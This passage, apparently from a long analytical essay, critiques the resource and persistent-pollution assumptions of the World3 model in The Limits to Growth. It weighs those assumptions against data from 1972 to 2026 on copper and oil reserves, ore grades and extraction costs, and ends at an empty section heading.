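Nine of the 19 resources had an exponential index of 22 years or less. Adding these figures to the year of publication gave apparent depletion dates of 1981 for gold, 1990 for zinc, 1992 for petroleum and 1993 for copper. Environmental organisations cited the table to support their own arguments. The reviewers Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross used it soon after publication to criticise the whole book. Writers such as Ronald Bailey and George Goodman did so again in the 1990s, when most of the dates had passed and none of these materials had run out.

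The chemist Ugo Bardi replied in *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011) that Meadows and colleagues never told readers of the book to take these numbers as predictions. He suggested that people seized on them because they were the only tangible figures about real resources. Much in the book supports him. Right after presenting the indices, Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual availability would depend on factors far more complicated than either index could express, including ore grades, production costs, new mining technology and substitution. The fivefold column, in which every resource lasts beyond 2000 when counted from 1972, also shows that they did not regard known reserves as final.

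Still, it was easy to misread the book as predicting shortages in the 1990s. Meadows and colleagues wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth", and they called the exponential index the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth in its use continued. They also opened the discussion by quoting another source's warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century even at higher prices.

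Meadows and colleagues were themselves looking much further ahead. They expected the great majority of the important nonrenewable resources to be "extremely costly" a hundred years later, around 2072, whatever one assumed about discoveries, technology, substitution or recycling, as long as demand kept growing exponentially. Turner (2008), comparing the model with thirty years of data, likewise rejected the popular belief that the book had predicted collapse by the end of the twentieth century. Even the publicity text reprinted in Simmons's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* (2000) put the collapse "possibly within as little as 70 years", or about 2040.

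World3 does not predict exhaustion by the 1990s. If use grows at 4 per cent a year from 1970, about four-fifths of the model's resource stock is still in the ground in 1992, and extraction takes no more capital than in 1900. The fact that minerals outlasted the dates in the mineral table is therefore not evidence against the standard run. It does show that dividing reserves by use is a poor way to estimate how long a mineral will last, which matters for World3 because *The Limits to Growth* used the same table to justify the model's 250-year supply.

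### Lumping all resources together

Some critics thought the single stock was a mistake from the start. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who knew the model's programming language, called lumping resources together "extraordinarily meaningless" in *Energy at the Crossroads*. He contrasted liquid oil, which is relatively limited but highly substitutable, with phosphate rock, which has no substitute but exists in immense deposits. One number cannot describe resources this different, and the table in *The Limits to Growth* shows the same problem, with a static index of 11 years for gold and 2,300 for coal.

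The contents of the stock are unclear. A note in OpenModelica's translation of the sector describes it as mostly metals, measured in tons, and suggests that focusing on fossil fuels might make more sense today. In their 1974 technical report, Meadows's team included both fuels and metals. But the stock cannot be a literal count of tons, since the 1972 table lists 5 trillion tons of coal alone, five times World3's entire stock.

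In the technical report, the modellers argue that lumping all resources into one stock makes the model optimistic, because any resource can then replace any other at no cost and industry never stops for lack of a particular metal. For example, if industry gets half its materials from a resource with a static index of 50 years and half from one with 450 years, the combined index is 250 years. At 4 per cent growth, the first resource runs out after about 27 years, whereas the lumped stock lasts 60.

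This defence works only if the scarce resource is essential. World3 allows free substitution among the resources in its stock but none from outside it, such as sunlight for coal or sewage for phosphate rock. It can therefore show an economy using a scarce material more slowly, but not moving away from it. Lumping resources together overstates the first kind of substitution and understates the second. Gordon (1976), an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, thought the second error far more serious. He called the study "strikingly oblivious to known technological possibilities" and referred readers to *The Age of Substitutability*, an article by H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg.

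### A fixed stock estimated from reserves

A second objection is to the estimate of 1 trillion units and the idea that any such number can stay fixed. Reserves include only the deposits that companies have proved and can mine profitably. Resources also include deposits that people expect to find or to become able to mine. Exploration costs money, so mining companies have little reason to prove deposits they will not need for decades, and a static index of thirty years may mean only that they have stopped looking for now. Reserves also grow when a higher price or a better process turns worthless rock into ore.

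A discussion of these measures published by the International Institute for Environment and Development cites *The Limits to Growth* as a study that increased reserves "in an arbitrary manner". It makes the same criticism of resource estimates, because neither figure is a fixed stock that shows how much remains available. Resource estimates depend on judgements about future technique and prices, and people revise them as these change. In the discussion, the preferred physical measure is the resource base, meaning all of a mineral in the earth's crust.

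Meadows's team could answer that World3 does not use reserves. According to the technical report, the model does not distinguish between discovered and undiscovered resources, so its stock already includes later discoveries. Meadows and colleagues also regarded the model's figure of 250 years as generous, and told readers to check it against the static indices in their mineral table. Only chromium and coal exceed 250 years there, and the median of the 19 minerals is 40 years, about a sixth of the model's figure.

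It is therefore unfair to say that World3's modellers simply mistook reserves for resources, though many readers of the mineral table did. But the modellers' comparison does not support the 250-year figure. If a static index mostly reflects how far ahead companies choose to explore, six times that index is no better guide to what is in the ground. Aluminium and iron make up about 8 and 5 per cent of the earth's crust, and the world will never dig up all of either. Their supply depends on how much poorer the rock can get before it costs too much to mine.

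Meadows and colleagues also made the more basic point that the materials in the crust may be vast but are not infinite. Gordon accepted this, calling ultimate limits to growth "incontrovertible", but he described the claim of imminent and stringent physical limits as "unproven and unprovable". These positions are consistent, because the finiteness of the crust does not show whether a limit is one century away or a hundred centuries away. World3's conclusions require the nearer date, which rests only on the model's estimate of the stock and its curve of rising costs.

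### Rising costs and better technique

William Page of the Sussex group criticized the cost curve in his chapter on the resource sector in *Models of Doom*. He objected that extraction in World3 becomes more expensive as the stock shrinks, with no allowance for improvements in exploration, mining and processing that could offset the rise. In the past, such improvements had let miners work poorer ores without a lasting rise in cost, and had enlarged the stock worth mining. Page saw no good reason to assume that they would stop doing so.

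Cole's *Models of doom* contains the Sussex critique and a reply by Meadows's team. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, calls the volume the most carefully argued rebuttal of the 1972 book. The dispute over resources was about whether technology would continue to offset the decline in ore quality. According to Julien and Freeman, the modellers argued that diminishing returns would soon prevent this.

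The extraction table does allow for technical progress. Miners take the best deposits first, so the ore should already be much worse by the time 40 per cent of the stock has gone. Yet the extraction share is still 5 per cent at that point, as it was in 1900, which implies that better technique has cancelled the whole effect of depletion. The share then rises tenfold while the next 30 per cent of the stock is used up, which implies that better technique offsets almost none of the further depletion. Nothing in the sector explains why progress should stop working at that point.

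Meadows's team had also modelled technology and substitution explicitly for a single metal. William Behrens, who handled resources for the project, simulated a mineral like chromium with a static index of 400 years, and the 1972 book reproduced his results. Mining technology improves exponentially, which at first keeps the price low and constant even as the ore gets poorer. Later, technology can no longer offset the decline in ore quality, and costs rise slowly, then very fast. Buyers use chromium more efficiently and switch to other metals, which eventually replace it in 60 per cent of its original uses. After 125 years, about 5 per cent of the supply is left, at a prohibitive price. Doubling the known reserves extends the period of use only to 145 years.

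Behrens's simulation answers the charge that the team had never thought about technology. It also implies that prices will be a poor test of the theory for decades, because both sides expect a long period of cheap metal. But it does not settle the dispute with Page. The metal becomes unaffordable because Behrens assumed a fixed stock and a cost that eventually rises faster than technology can lower it, and Page disputed both assumptions.

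The extraction table can be used to test how much difference Page's objection would make. If a single improvement halved the extraction share at every level of depletion, capital would stop growing when about 16 per cent of the stock was left instead of 34 per cent. With use growing at 4 per cent a year, this would postpone the end of growth by only five or six years.

Suppose extraction technology keeps improving, cutting the share of capital that extraction needs by 2 per cent every year from 1970. When only 30 per cent of the stock is left, in the early 2020s, extraction takes about 18 per cent of capital instead of 50. The share never reaches the 39 per cent at which growth stops. But the stock still runs out by about 2029, because it was fixed at the start and better extraction does not add to it. In World3, then, continued progress in extraction can prevent the squeeze on capital without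 preventing the collapse.

That result comes from treating the size of the stock and the cost of mining it separately. In practice they are closely connected, because cheaper mining makes it worthwhile to dig rock that nobody counted before. Wolfram's instructions for a later run with more plentiful resources partly connect them by having the user double the stock to 2 trillion units and replace the extraction table. But the user must make both changes by hand, and rising costs in the simulated economy do not cause either one.

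Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, two of Gordon's colleagues, had warned in the *Washington Post* on the day of the book's launch that its results were very sensitive to "highly uncertain and ill-defined relationships". The extraction table fits that description well. It has eleven points, and the standard run depends mainly on the four that cover the fall from 60 to 30 per cent of the stock. The modellers could not work out how steep the curve should be between those points from its flat part or from the world's experience up to 1970, when depletion had barely begun.

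## Reserves, ore grades and extraction costs since 1972

Two assumptions end growth in the standard run: a fixed resource stock and a steep rise in the share of capital used for extraction. More than fifty years of mining and drilling now provide evidence about both.

### Copper and petroleum since 1970

In their 1972 mineral table, Meadows and colleagues gave copper reserves as 308 million tons. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has since taken over these statistics, and its *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) puts 1970 reserves at about 280 million metric tons. The two figures agree if the table used American short tons of 907 kilograms. Since 1970, mines have produced about 712 million metric tons, two and a half times that year's reserves, yet reserves in 2024 were about 980 million metric tons.

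The exponential index gave copper 21 years. It failed mainly because mining companies added about 1.4 billion tons to reserves. What they have mined since 1970 and what they still hold come to 1.7 billion tons, six times the 1970 reserves, so even the table's fivefold column was too low for copper. Output also grew more slowly than the table assumed. Mines produced 5.9 million tons in 1970 (Goff 2025, *Resource Shortages*) and about 23 million in 2025 (Flanagan 2026, *Copper*, the USGS's yearly summary for the metal), which is growth of about 2.5 per cent a year instead of 4.6. This slower growth explains little, because at 2.5 per cent the same formula still gives only 26 years.

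Estimates of the world's copper resources have grown as well. In 1970 geologists put them at 1.6 billion tons. Subtracting the 712 million tons mined since then would leave about 890 million, less than today's reserves alone. Flanagan gives the current USGS estimate as 1.5 billion tons in identified deposits and another 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

For petroleum, the table listed reserves of 455 billion barrels, or 31 years' supply, which implies that the world was using about 15 billion barrels a year. According to Shale Magazine, proved reserves at the end of 2020 were 1.7 trillion barrels, enough for about 53.5 years, which implies yearly output of about 32 billion barrels. If output grew steadily between 1970 and 2020, at 1.5 per cent a year, oil companies pumped about 1.1 trillion barrels in those fifty years, well over twice the 1970 reserves. The true total is probably somewhat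 higher, since output grew fastest in the early 1970s. Past output and remaining reserves together come to about 2.8 trillion barrels, six times the 1970 reserves.

Figures for oil reserves are less reliable than those for copper. The 2026 edition of the *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* still uses figures from 2020 because its compilers were reviewing their method. Venezuela reports the largest reserves, 304 billion barrels, but much of that is heavy oil that is hard to extract. Goff recalls that in 1998 the oil analysts Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère accused companies and governments of systematically inflating their reserve figures. Even without Venezuela, however, the world total is three times that of 1970.

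Campbell and Laherrère also predicted that world output would peak by 2010. It was still rising in 2025, when the Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas reserves* forecast an average of 98.75 million barrels a day, up from 96.26 million in 2024. American oil shows how such forecasts fail. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US output would peak around 1965. It peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to 5 million by 2008. Then companies combined hydraulic fracturing with horizontal drilling to release oil from shale, and output rose to 12.9 million by 2023. Defenders of Hubbert's method reply that it covers only conventional oil, but then its forecast holds only for rocks that people already knew how to exploit.

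### How reserves grow while miners use them up

Ignoring losses in processing, the poorest ore that counts as reserves has a grade, or metal content, of

cut-off grade = cost of mining and processing a ton of ore ÷ price of a ton of metal.

If a ton of ore costs $40 to mine and process, and copper sells for $4,000 a ton, the cut-off grade is 1 per cent. If the cost halves or the price doubles, rock with 0.5 per cent copper becomes ore, and reserves increase without any new discoveries.

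Companies also add to reserves by drilling. They often know roughly how far an ore body extends long before they have drilled enough to count it as reserves. According to a discussion published by the International Institute for Environment and Development, companies in many mineral industries gain little by drilling more once their reserves equal 20 to 30 years of output. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, a dollar of profit thirty years away is worth about ten cents today.

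Goff, following the geologist Friedrich-Wilhelm Wellmer, describes how the market keeps the ratio of reserves to output roughly steady. Companies explore more when the ratio falls and less when it rises. In system dynamics this is a balancing loop, and World3 does not include it.

The table below compares the 1972 figures for five materials with output and reserves since then. The latest reserves of zinc, lead and silver are calculated from Goff's ratios and output figures for 2020. The output totals for these three and for petroleum are estimates that assume steady growth between 1970 and 2020. For copper, the same method gives a total within 10% of the USGS figure.

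| Material | Reserves around 1970 | Output since then | Latest reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper (million tons) | 280 | 712 | 980 |
| Petroleum (billion barrels) | 455 | about 1,100 | 1,700 |
| Zinc (million tons) | 112 | about 420 | about 250 |
| Lead (million tons) | 83 | about 190 | about 90 |
| Silver (thousand tons) | 171 | about 770 | about 540 |

For every resource in the table, the world has used more than twice the reserves of 1970 and now has more left than it had then, though only slightly more for lead. Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues, in *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, tested the pattern statistically for 48 minerals from 1957 to 2015. Output of most of them rose, while the ratio of reserves to output stayed around a median of 50 years. The ratio trended downward only for iron ore and soda ash.

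Reserves have not grown for every mineral. Gavin Mudd's *Assessing the Availability of Global Metals and Minerals for the Sustainable Century* (2021) reports gradual declines in tin and antimony reserves, probably because these are small markets that attract little exploration. The total amount of mercury ever mined has levelled off, which Mudd attributes mainly to falling demand for a toxic metal. The ratio of bauxite reserves to annual output fell from 203 years in 1970 to 82 in 2020, only because output rose nearly sevenfold, faster than reserves.

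A steady ratio of reserves to production does not show that plenty remains, because mining companies can keep replacing the reserves they use until little is left in the ground to add. The reserve figures can also be out of date. USGS compiles them from governments, companies and trade journals rather than measuring reserves itself, and it sometimes repeats a country's old figure for years because nobody has supplied a new one.

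### Ore grades and the energy cost of extraction

Reserves can grow even as extraction becomes more expensive if companies replace rich ore with poor ore that takes more machinery and fuel. Producing a ton of copper means digging, hauling and grinding 100 tons of ore at a grade of 1 per cent, and 200 tons at 0.5 per cent.

Goff reports a study by Calvo and colleagues (2016) of Chile, the largest copper producer. Between 2003 and 2013 the average grade of Chilean ore fell by about 25 per cent, so each ton of copper required a third more ore. Output rose by 30 per cent and energy use by 46 per cent, so each ton of copper took about 12 per cent more energy. Energy per ton rose much less than ore per ton, partly because the energy used in smelting and refining depends on the quantity of metal. Better equipment may also have helped. If energy per ton rose at this rate for fifty years, it would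 increase by nearly 80 per cent.

Rötzer and Schmidt (2018) denied that falling ore grades are a sign of depletion. During the twentieth century, open-pit mining, mechanisation and froth flotation, which uses bubbles to separate copper minerals from crushed rock, turned waste rock into ore. Companies mine poorer ore because they have learned to do so profitably and because demand has grown. High-grade deposits are still known and in production.

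A ton of copper should cost more to produce if depletion is lowering the average grade, but the same or less if better technique is. The extra energy used in Chile is weak evidence of depletion. However, copper prices roughly quadrupled over the same decade, which would also have made poorer ore worth mining.

For oil and gas, the usual measure is the energy return on energy invested, meaning the energy obtained divided by the energy used to obtain it. Gagnon, Hall and Brinker estimated in 2009 that the world average at the wellhead was about 26 to 1 in 1992, 35 to 1 in 1999 and 18 to 1 in 2006. They had to convert oil companies' spending into energy, so the estimated return can fall in a boom, when rigs and crews become more expensive, even if the geology has not changed. The estimates also cover only 14 years, too few to establish a long-run trend.

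A fall in the energy return matters more when the return is already low. Extraction uses a share of the energy produced equal to one divided by the return, which is 3 per cent at 35 to 1 and under 6 per cent at 18 to 1, but 20 per cent at 5 to 1 and 50 per cent at 2 to 1. The return can therefore fall a long way with little effect on the rest of the economy, but further falls then sharply reduce the energy left for other uses. World3's extraction table has a similar shape, so a sudden squeeze is possible in principle. Whether one is coming depends on how fast the return falls, which the formula cannot predict.

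### Productivity and mining's share of the economy

Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, looked for signs of depletion in American productivity figures. If deposits were getting worse faster than technique improved, output per hour in mining and drilling should have grown slowly or fallen. Nordhaus reported these growth rates, in per cent a year:

| Industry | 1947–65 | 1965–73 | 1973–89 |
|---|---|---|---|
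| Iron mining | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Copper mining | 3.4 | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Coal mining | 6.1 | −1.0 | 3.4 |
| Oil and gas | 3.5 (from 1959) | 4.3 | −3.5 |
| All nonfarm business | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Copper miners produced about two and a half times as much per hour in 1989 as in 1973. Output per hour in iron and coal mining also grew far faster than in the rest of American business. In oil and gas, it fell by more than half between 1973 and 1982, then recovered part of the loss. Some of that fall may reflect the high prices of the 1970s, which made it profitable to drill poor prospects. Nordhaus called the evidence mixed. Studies attributed about a quarter of a percentage point of the 1.5-point slowdown in US productivity growth up to 1980 to depletion, defined broadly to include the cost of controlling pollution.

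The table measures labour, but the relevant input in World3 is capital. A mine that buys larger trucks moves more ore per hour of labour but uses more capital, as one would expect from the model. Nordhaus acknowledged that output per hour has major shortcomings as a measure for such capital-intensive industries.

No standard statistic matches World3's extraction share, but mining's share of the economy gives a rough check. Nordhaus put it at less than 3 per cent of real US output in 1979. Sales give an estimate for the world today. At $70 a barrel, the oil produced in 2025 was worth about $2.5 trillion. Copper, at the London price that Flanagan gives, was worth about $220 billion, and Mudd valued coal output in 2020 at $603 billion. Together these make up about 3 per cent of a world economy of around $115 trillion, and natural gas and other minerals would add another one or two percentage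 points.

That is a larger share of industry alone, since services make up most of the economy. Mining also uses more capital per dollar of sales than most industries. The comparison is therefore too coarse to show whether the share of capital going to extraction has doubled since 1970. But a tenfold increase, which the extraction table implies as the stock falls from 60 to 30 per cent of its original size, would be hard to miss.

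### Has technique won, or has the steep part not arrived?

William Page of the Sussex group expected better techniques to keep offsetting poorer ore, and for metals they largely have. Reserves have increased, American miners have become much more productive, and Pretis and colleagues found no significant price trend for nearly all the minerals they studied. A defender of World3 can reply that the model's steep rise in extraction costs begins only once 40 per cent of the stock has gone, and that this point has not yet been reached.

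The strength of this reply depends on where the world now stands on the model's curve for the share of industrial capital used in extraction. If resource use had grown at 4 per cent a year, industrial capital would have stopped growing around 2019, but it did not. Copper output actually grew at about 2.5 per cent a year and oil output at about 1.5 per cent. At copper's rate, the flat stretch of the curve ends around 2016, extraction takes about 14 per cent of industrial capital today, and capital stops growing around 2033. At oil's rate, the flat stretch ends about now and capital stops growing around 2050. The extra energy used in Chilean mining and the lower energy return on oil could be the start of the rise that follows the flat stretch.

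Slower growth also weakens the argument in *The Limits to Growth* that the size of the stock hardly matters. Doubling the stock adds about 16 years of supply at 4 per cent growth, but 25 years at 2.5 per cent and nearly 40 at 1.5 per cent.

The size of the stock is also very uncertain. By the 1970 estimate of copper resources, miners have since taken about 45 per cent of what was then left, which would put copper on the rising part of the curve. By the current USGS estimate, they have taken only about 15 per cent of the original copper, which is well within the flat part. One can always defend the curve by assuming a larger stock, but each increase delays the crisis, and the 1972 warning was about the next hundred years. The evidence so far favours Page on metals but is less clear on oil, because the reserve figures are poor and the energy estimates are few and unreliable.

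### Copper and battery metals in 2025 and 2026

Warnings of metal shortages became common again in 2025 and 2026, especially for copper and battery metals. Few of them are based on the earth running out of metal. Northey and colleagues (2014) did base a forecast on depletion, predicting that copper output would peak in the early 2030s and nearly cease by 2100. They assumed that about 1.86 billion tons were recoverable, not much more than the copper in deposits that geologists have already identified. Goff suspects that this figure is too low because it does not change with prices or improvements in technique. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016), in *Mineral resources*, rejected all forecasts that exhaustion would cause a peak within 20 to 30 years, although they expected short-term disruptions.

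The 5 billion tons in the USGS resource estimate would last over 200 years at the present rate of use, but only about 75 years if use kept growing at 2.5 per cent a year.

A more immediate concern is that companies may not build mines fast enough. In 2025 the International Energy Agency warned that copper supply from existing and planned mines could fall 30 per cent short of demand by 2035. It blamed falling ore grades, rising costs and a lack of new discoveries, so geology plays some part. But such a figure compares announced mines with expected demand. If the gap began to open, prices would rise, buyers would use less copper or replace it, for example with aluminium in power cables, and more mines would become profitable. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, however, so a shortage could last a long time even with plenty of copper in the ground.

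Recent output shows that copper supply has little slack. GlobalData's *Global Copper Mining Market Analysis* estimates that output grew only 0.8 per cent in 2025, because production fell in Indonesia, Chile and several other countries, and forecasts growth of 2.3 per cent in 2026. Flanagan reports that lower ore grades and plant shutdowns limited output at several American mines in 2025.

Trade policy can make a metal look scarce when it isn't. The American copper price was heading for a record average of $4.80 a pound in 2025, against $4.40 in London, and analysts mainly blamed uncertainty about US tariffs. US imports of refined copper nearly doubled that year, and stocks held by American producers, consumers and metal exchanges rose from 123,000 to 450,000 tons. World3 does not divide the world into countries, so it cannot represent this effect.

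Battery metals and rare earths are more exposed to such disruptions because a few countries dominate supply. Mudd put China's share of rare earth mining at 71 per cent in 2019. In 2026 the USGS listed 14 minerals for which China restricts exports to the United States. Sudden shocks can have the same effect. *The Future Demand and Supply of Critical Minerals* reports that nickel, which had usually cost $10,000 to $20,000 a ton, briefly passed $48,000 in March 2022 after Russia, the third-largest producer, invaded Ukraine.

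Demand for these metals is also growing much faster than demand for copper. Lithium mines outside the United States produced 6,100 tons in 1994, while world output in 2025 was about 290,000 tons. That is growth of more than 12 per cent a year, or a doubling in under six years. Mudd cites projections that demand for battery metals could rise as much as tenfold by 2040. At such rates, miners have to find and develop deposits quickly, although large-scale lithium mining is so recent that nobody has had much reason to look for all the lithium there is.

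## The persistent pollution assumption

Pollution can end growth in World3 even when resources do not. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resource stock in the 1972 book, industry grew for longer before pollution caused a collapse. Readers who reject the model's resource assumption still have to consider its pollution assumption, which has weaker evidence behind it.

The pollution sector tracks a single stock of persistent pollution, which Meadows and colleagues defined as long-lived pollutants that spread around the globe, such as lead, mercury, asbestos, stable pesticides and radioactive isotopes. The model includes short-lived air pollution only through a small table in the farm sector that lowers crop yields once industrial output passes ten times its 1970 level.

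### How pollution builds up

Industry and farming both generate persistent pollution:

pollution generated per year = resource use × 0.02 × 0.1 × 10 + farm inputs in dollars × 0.001.

Wolfram's *Pollution_Dynamics*, which documents a later translation of the sector, labels the constants. Persistent materials make up 2 per cent of the resources industry uses, a tenth of them escape into the environment, and each escaped ton counts as ten units on a toxicity index. Each $1,000 of farm inputs adds one unit. WorldDynamics reprints the data Meadows's team used to test the sector in isolation. Those data imply that in 1970 industry generated about 79 million units and farming about 66 million.

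New pollution in the model causes harm only after a delay averaging 20 years, which represents the time a substance takes to travel through air, soil, water and food chains. The pollution that took effect in 1970 therefore dated mostly from around 1950, when the world generated about 65 million units a year, less than half the 1970 amount.

Natural processes then remove it:

removal per year = stock of pollution ÷ (1.4 × half-life).

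The half-life is the time nature takes to remove half of the stock. Dividing the stock by 1.4 times the half-life gives the amount removed each year (1.4 is roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). In 1970 the stock is 136 million units and the half-life is 1.5 years, so removal is about 65 million units a year. That was roughly the amount arriving each year, but emissions were already more than twice that. If emissions had stayed at their 1970 level, the pollution index would still have risen from 1 to about 2.4.

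### Why removal has a ceiling

Meadows's team assumed that heavy pollution overloads nature's capacity to absorb more, so the half-life lengthens as pollution builds up. The table is a straight line. It multiplies the half-life by 11 when pollution is 251 times its 1970 level, by 21 at 501 times, and so on up to 41 at 1,001 times. If P is the pollution index, then for any P above 1

half-life = 1.5 × (0.96 + 0.04 × P) years.

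Putting this into the removal equation gives

removal as a multiple of its 1970 rate = P ÷ (0.96 + 0.04 × P).

When P is large, the 0.96 hardly matters and the result approaches 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25.

| Pollution index | Half-life (years) | Removal (1970 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 20.2 |
| 500 | 31 | 23.9 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 24.4 |

If pollution arrives at a steady rate, the index settles at the level where removal equals arrival. That level is 6 at five times the 1970 rate, 16 at ten times, and 96 at twenty times. Above 25 times the 1970 rate, removal stays below arrival throughout the table's range, and pollution keeps accumulating for as long as emissions stay that high.

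The ceiling of 25 times the 1970 removal rate is 1.6 billion units a year, which is only about 11 times the emissions of 1970 because emissions already exceeded removal that year. Ten billion people using seven units of resources each, as Americans did in 1970, would generate 1.4 billion units from industry alone, enough to hold the index at about 150. Farm inputs of $150 a hectare on today's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland would add another 0.24 billion and take the total over the ceiling. With its original constants, World3 cannot sustain a large population at the American standard of 1970, however many resources it has.

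Thissen and De Mol (1978), in *The Agricultural and Persistent Pollution Subsystems in World3*, analyzed the two sectors with methods from control engineering. They found the pollution sector fairly inactive in the standard run, where pollution peaks some twenty years after industrial output per person begins to fall, too late to have stopped growth. Under other conditions pollution could jump to high levels, which they traced to the assumption about absorption.

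### Damage to land and to people

Persistent pollution does harm through two tables, one for the fertility of farmland and one for life expectancy.

| Pollution index | Fertility lost each year | Direct cut in life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 30% | 3% |
| 30 | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 50% | 15% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% |

The fertility table ends at an index of 30, and the loss stays at 50 per cent a year beyond that. Land does not lose all its fertility, because it also recovers. Each year it regains a fraction of the gap between its present and its original fertility, and that fraction is 1 divided by the recovery time. Losses and gains balance when

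fertility = original fertility ÷ (1 + yearly loss × recovery time).

Suppose people eat twice the subsistence diet, farmers spend 7 per cent of their inputs on maintaining the soil, and the recovery time is three years. If the pollution index rises to 10, fertility falls towards 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 3), or 77 per cent of its original value. Yields are proportional to fertility, so food falls too. World3 cuts maintenance whenever food runs short, which slows recovery. With land and total farm inputs unchanged, the decline stops when the recovery time reaches nearly seven years. Fertility is then 59 per cent of its original value, and people eat 1.18 times the subsistence diet.

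According to the food table, that poorer diet lowers life expectancy by about 14 per cent, while the same pollution directly lowers it by 1 per cent. In the full model, society would respond by investing more in farming, which would restore some of the harvest but also slow industrial growth and generate more pollution from farm inputs.

Thissen (1978), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, found that World3 as a whole can sustain a much smaller population and much less food production than the maxima in its separate assumptions suggest. Thissen attributed this mainly to the effect of pollution on food.

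### What evidence the tables had behind them

Meadows and colleagues had good reason to worry about pollution. They wrote that virtually every pollutant measured over time seemed to be increasing exponentially. Atmospheric carbon dioxide was rising by about 0.2 per cent a year. American mercury consumption had grown steeply between 1946 and 1968, and users captured and recycled only 18 per cent of it. Ice cores from Greenland, far from any source, showed a steep increase in airborne lead. (The book gives this as 300 per cent yearly since 1940, which would multiply lead a trillionfold in twenty years, so they presumably meant 300 per cent in total.) The pesticide DDT had been found in human body fat from Alaska (3 parts per million) to Delhi (26 parts per million).

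Meadows and colleagues also had evidence for the delay. Jørgen Randers and Dennis Meadows had built a separate model of DDT as it evaporates from fields, falls into the sea, and passes from plankton to fish to people. They assumed that farmers would begin cutting DDT use in 1970 and stop in 2000. In the model, DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the cuts began and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Meadows and colleagues concluded that if a society waits for visible harm before acting, the harm will get much worse before it improves. That inference applies to any pollutant with a long delay and does not depend on World3.

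None of this evidence shows how much damage a given amount of pollution does. Meadows and colleagues estimated that 7 billion people living like Americans would put at least ten times the load at the time on the environment, and wrote that they had "no idea" whether natural systems could bear it. They called the global data on pollution and life expectancy meagre. The only statistical work they knew of relating concentrations to deaths was on air pollution, which the persistent pollution stock leaves out.

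The modellers openly explained how they chose the curve linking pollution to life expectancy. They reasoned that more pollution could not lengthen lives and probably had some effect, so the curve had to slope downwards. They tried several downward curves, found that the model's general behaviour hardly changed, and kept the one they thought most plausible. They argued that leaving the effect out would be a bigger error than guessing at it.

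That test covers the less important of the two tables. Changing the life expectancy curve makes little difference because most of the harm from pollution comes through food. The results depend heavily on the land fertility curve, which was not among the three World3 relationships that Meadows and colleagues explained in detail in the 1972 book. If land at a pollution index of 10 lost 1 per cent of its fertility a year instead of 10 per cent, fertility in the worked example would settle at about 97 per cent of its original value instead of 59 per cent.

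The half-life table goes even further beyond observation. Nobody had seen a persistent pollutant at hundreds of times its 1970 level worldwide, let alone measured how quickly nature removed it at that level. The initial half-life of 1.5 years is also odd. It may suit a substance that soil bacteria can break down, but lead and mercury are elements and never break down. They leave circulation only when something buries or traps them.

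### One total for unlike pollutants

In their chapter on pollution in *Models of Doom*, the Sussex group's critique, Pauline Marstrand and Craig Sinclair argued that pollutants differ too much in their sources, behaviour and effects to be added together. They also thought that a global total drew attention away from particular pollutants that governments could already control. Vaclav Smil objected to lumping pollutants together, as he did with resources. *Limits To Growth*, a University of Leeds programming course page, quotes his objection to combining "short-lived atmospheric gases with long-lived radioactive wastes".

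Meadows and colleagues anticipated such criticism. They argued that their definition excluded short-lived pollutants and that people could not understand a first model with many separate pollutants. This answers Smil's example but not the general objection. World3 adds 0.02 units of pollution for every ton of resources that industry uses, whether the ton is iron ore or mercury ore, so replacing a dangerous material with the same weight of a harmless one does not reduce pollution in the model.

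A shared limit on removal is even harder to defend. Lead in soil does not slow the decay of radioactive waste, so each pollutant has its own limit, and a large total can exaggerate the danger when every pollutant is well below its limit. A single total can also hide a danger, because a small amount of one pollutant can do great harm. Chemical companies made roughly a million tons a year of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. That was tiny compared with the billions of tons of coal and ore that people were mining, but it was enough to destroy much of the ozone over Antarctica each spring.

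### Global averages and local harm

The pollution that harms most people is local. Nordhaus quotes Wilfred Beckerman, who argued that the main environmental problems for the three-quarters of humanity living in developing countries were unsafe water, poor sanitation and decaying cities. Beckerman thought that becoming rich was the best and probably the only way for most countries to solve them. World3 includes only part of this argument, because higher income in the model funds health services that lengthen lives but never makes water or air cleaner.

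Modellers could answer that leaving out local pollution makes World3 optimistic. The World Health Organization attributes about 7 million early deaths a year to polluted air, mostly from smoke and fine particles, which are not included in World3's life expectancy table. But much of this pollution comes from poverty, for example from cooking over wood and dung. As people grow richer they switch to cleaner fuels, so adding local pollution to the model would not simply strengthen the case against growth.

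### Thresholds without data

Critics also attacked the damage tables for lacking evidence. Meadows and colleagues did not claim to have any, but argued that decision-makers had no perfect model to use instead, only mental models built from the same incomplete information with the assumptions left unstated.

MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, sides with the modellers on this point. He argues that the Sussex researchers demanded precise data from their opponents but dropped that standard when they included continued technical progress in their own calculations.

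The charge of a double standard is partly fair. If nobody knows what happens at fifty times the present level of pollution, nobody can be confident that it would be safe. But the same ignorance undermines the 1972 claim by Meadows and colleagues that a collapse is the most probable outcome. Their tables justify caution about large increases in any long-lived pollutant but cannot show where the danger begins.

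### Paying to clean up

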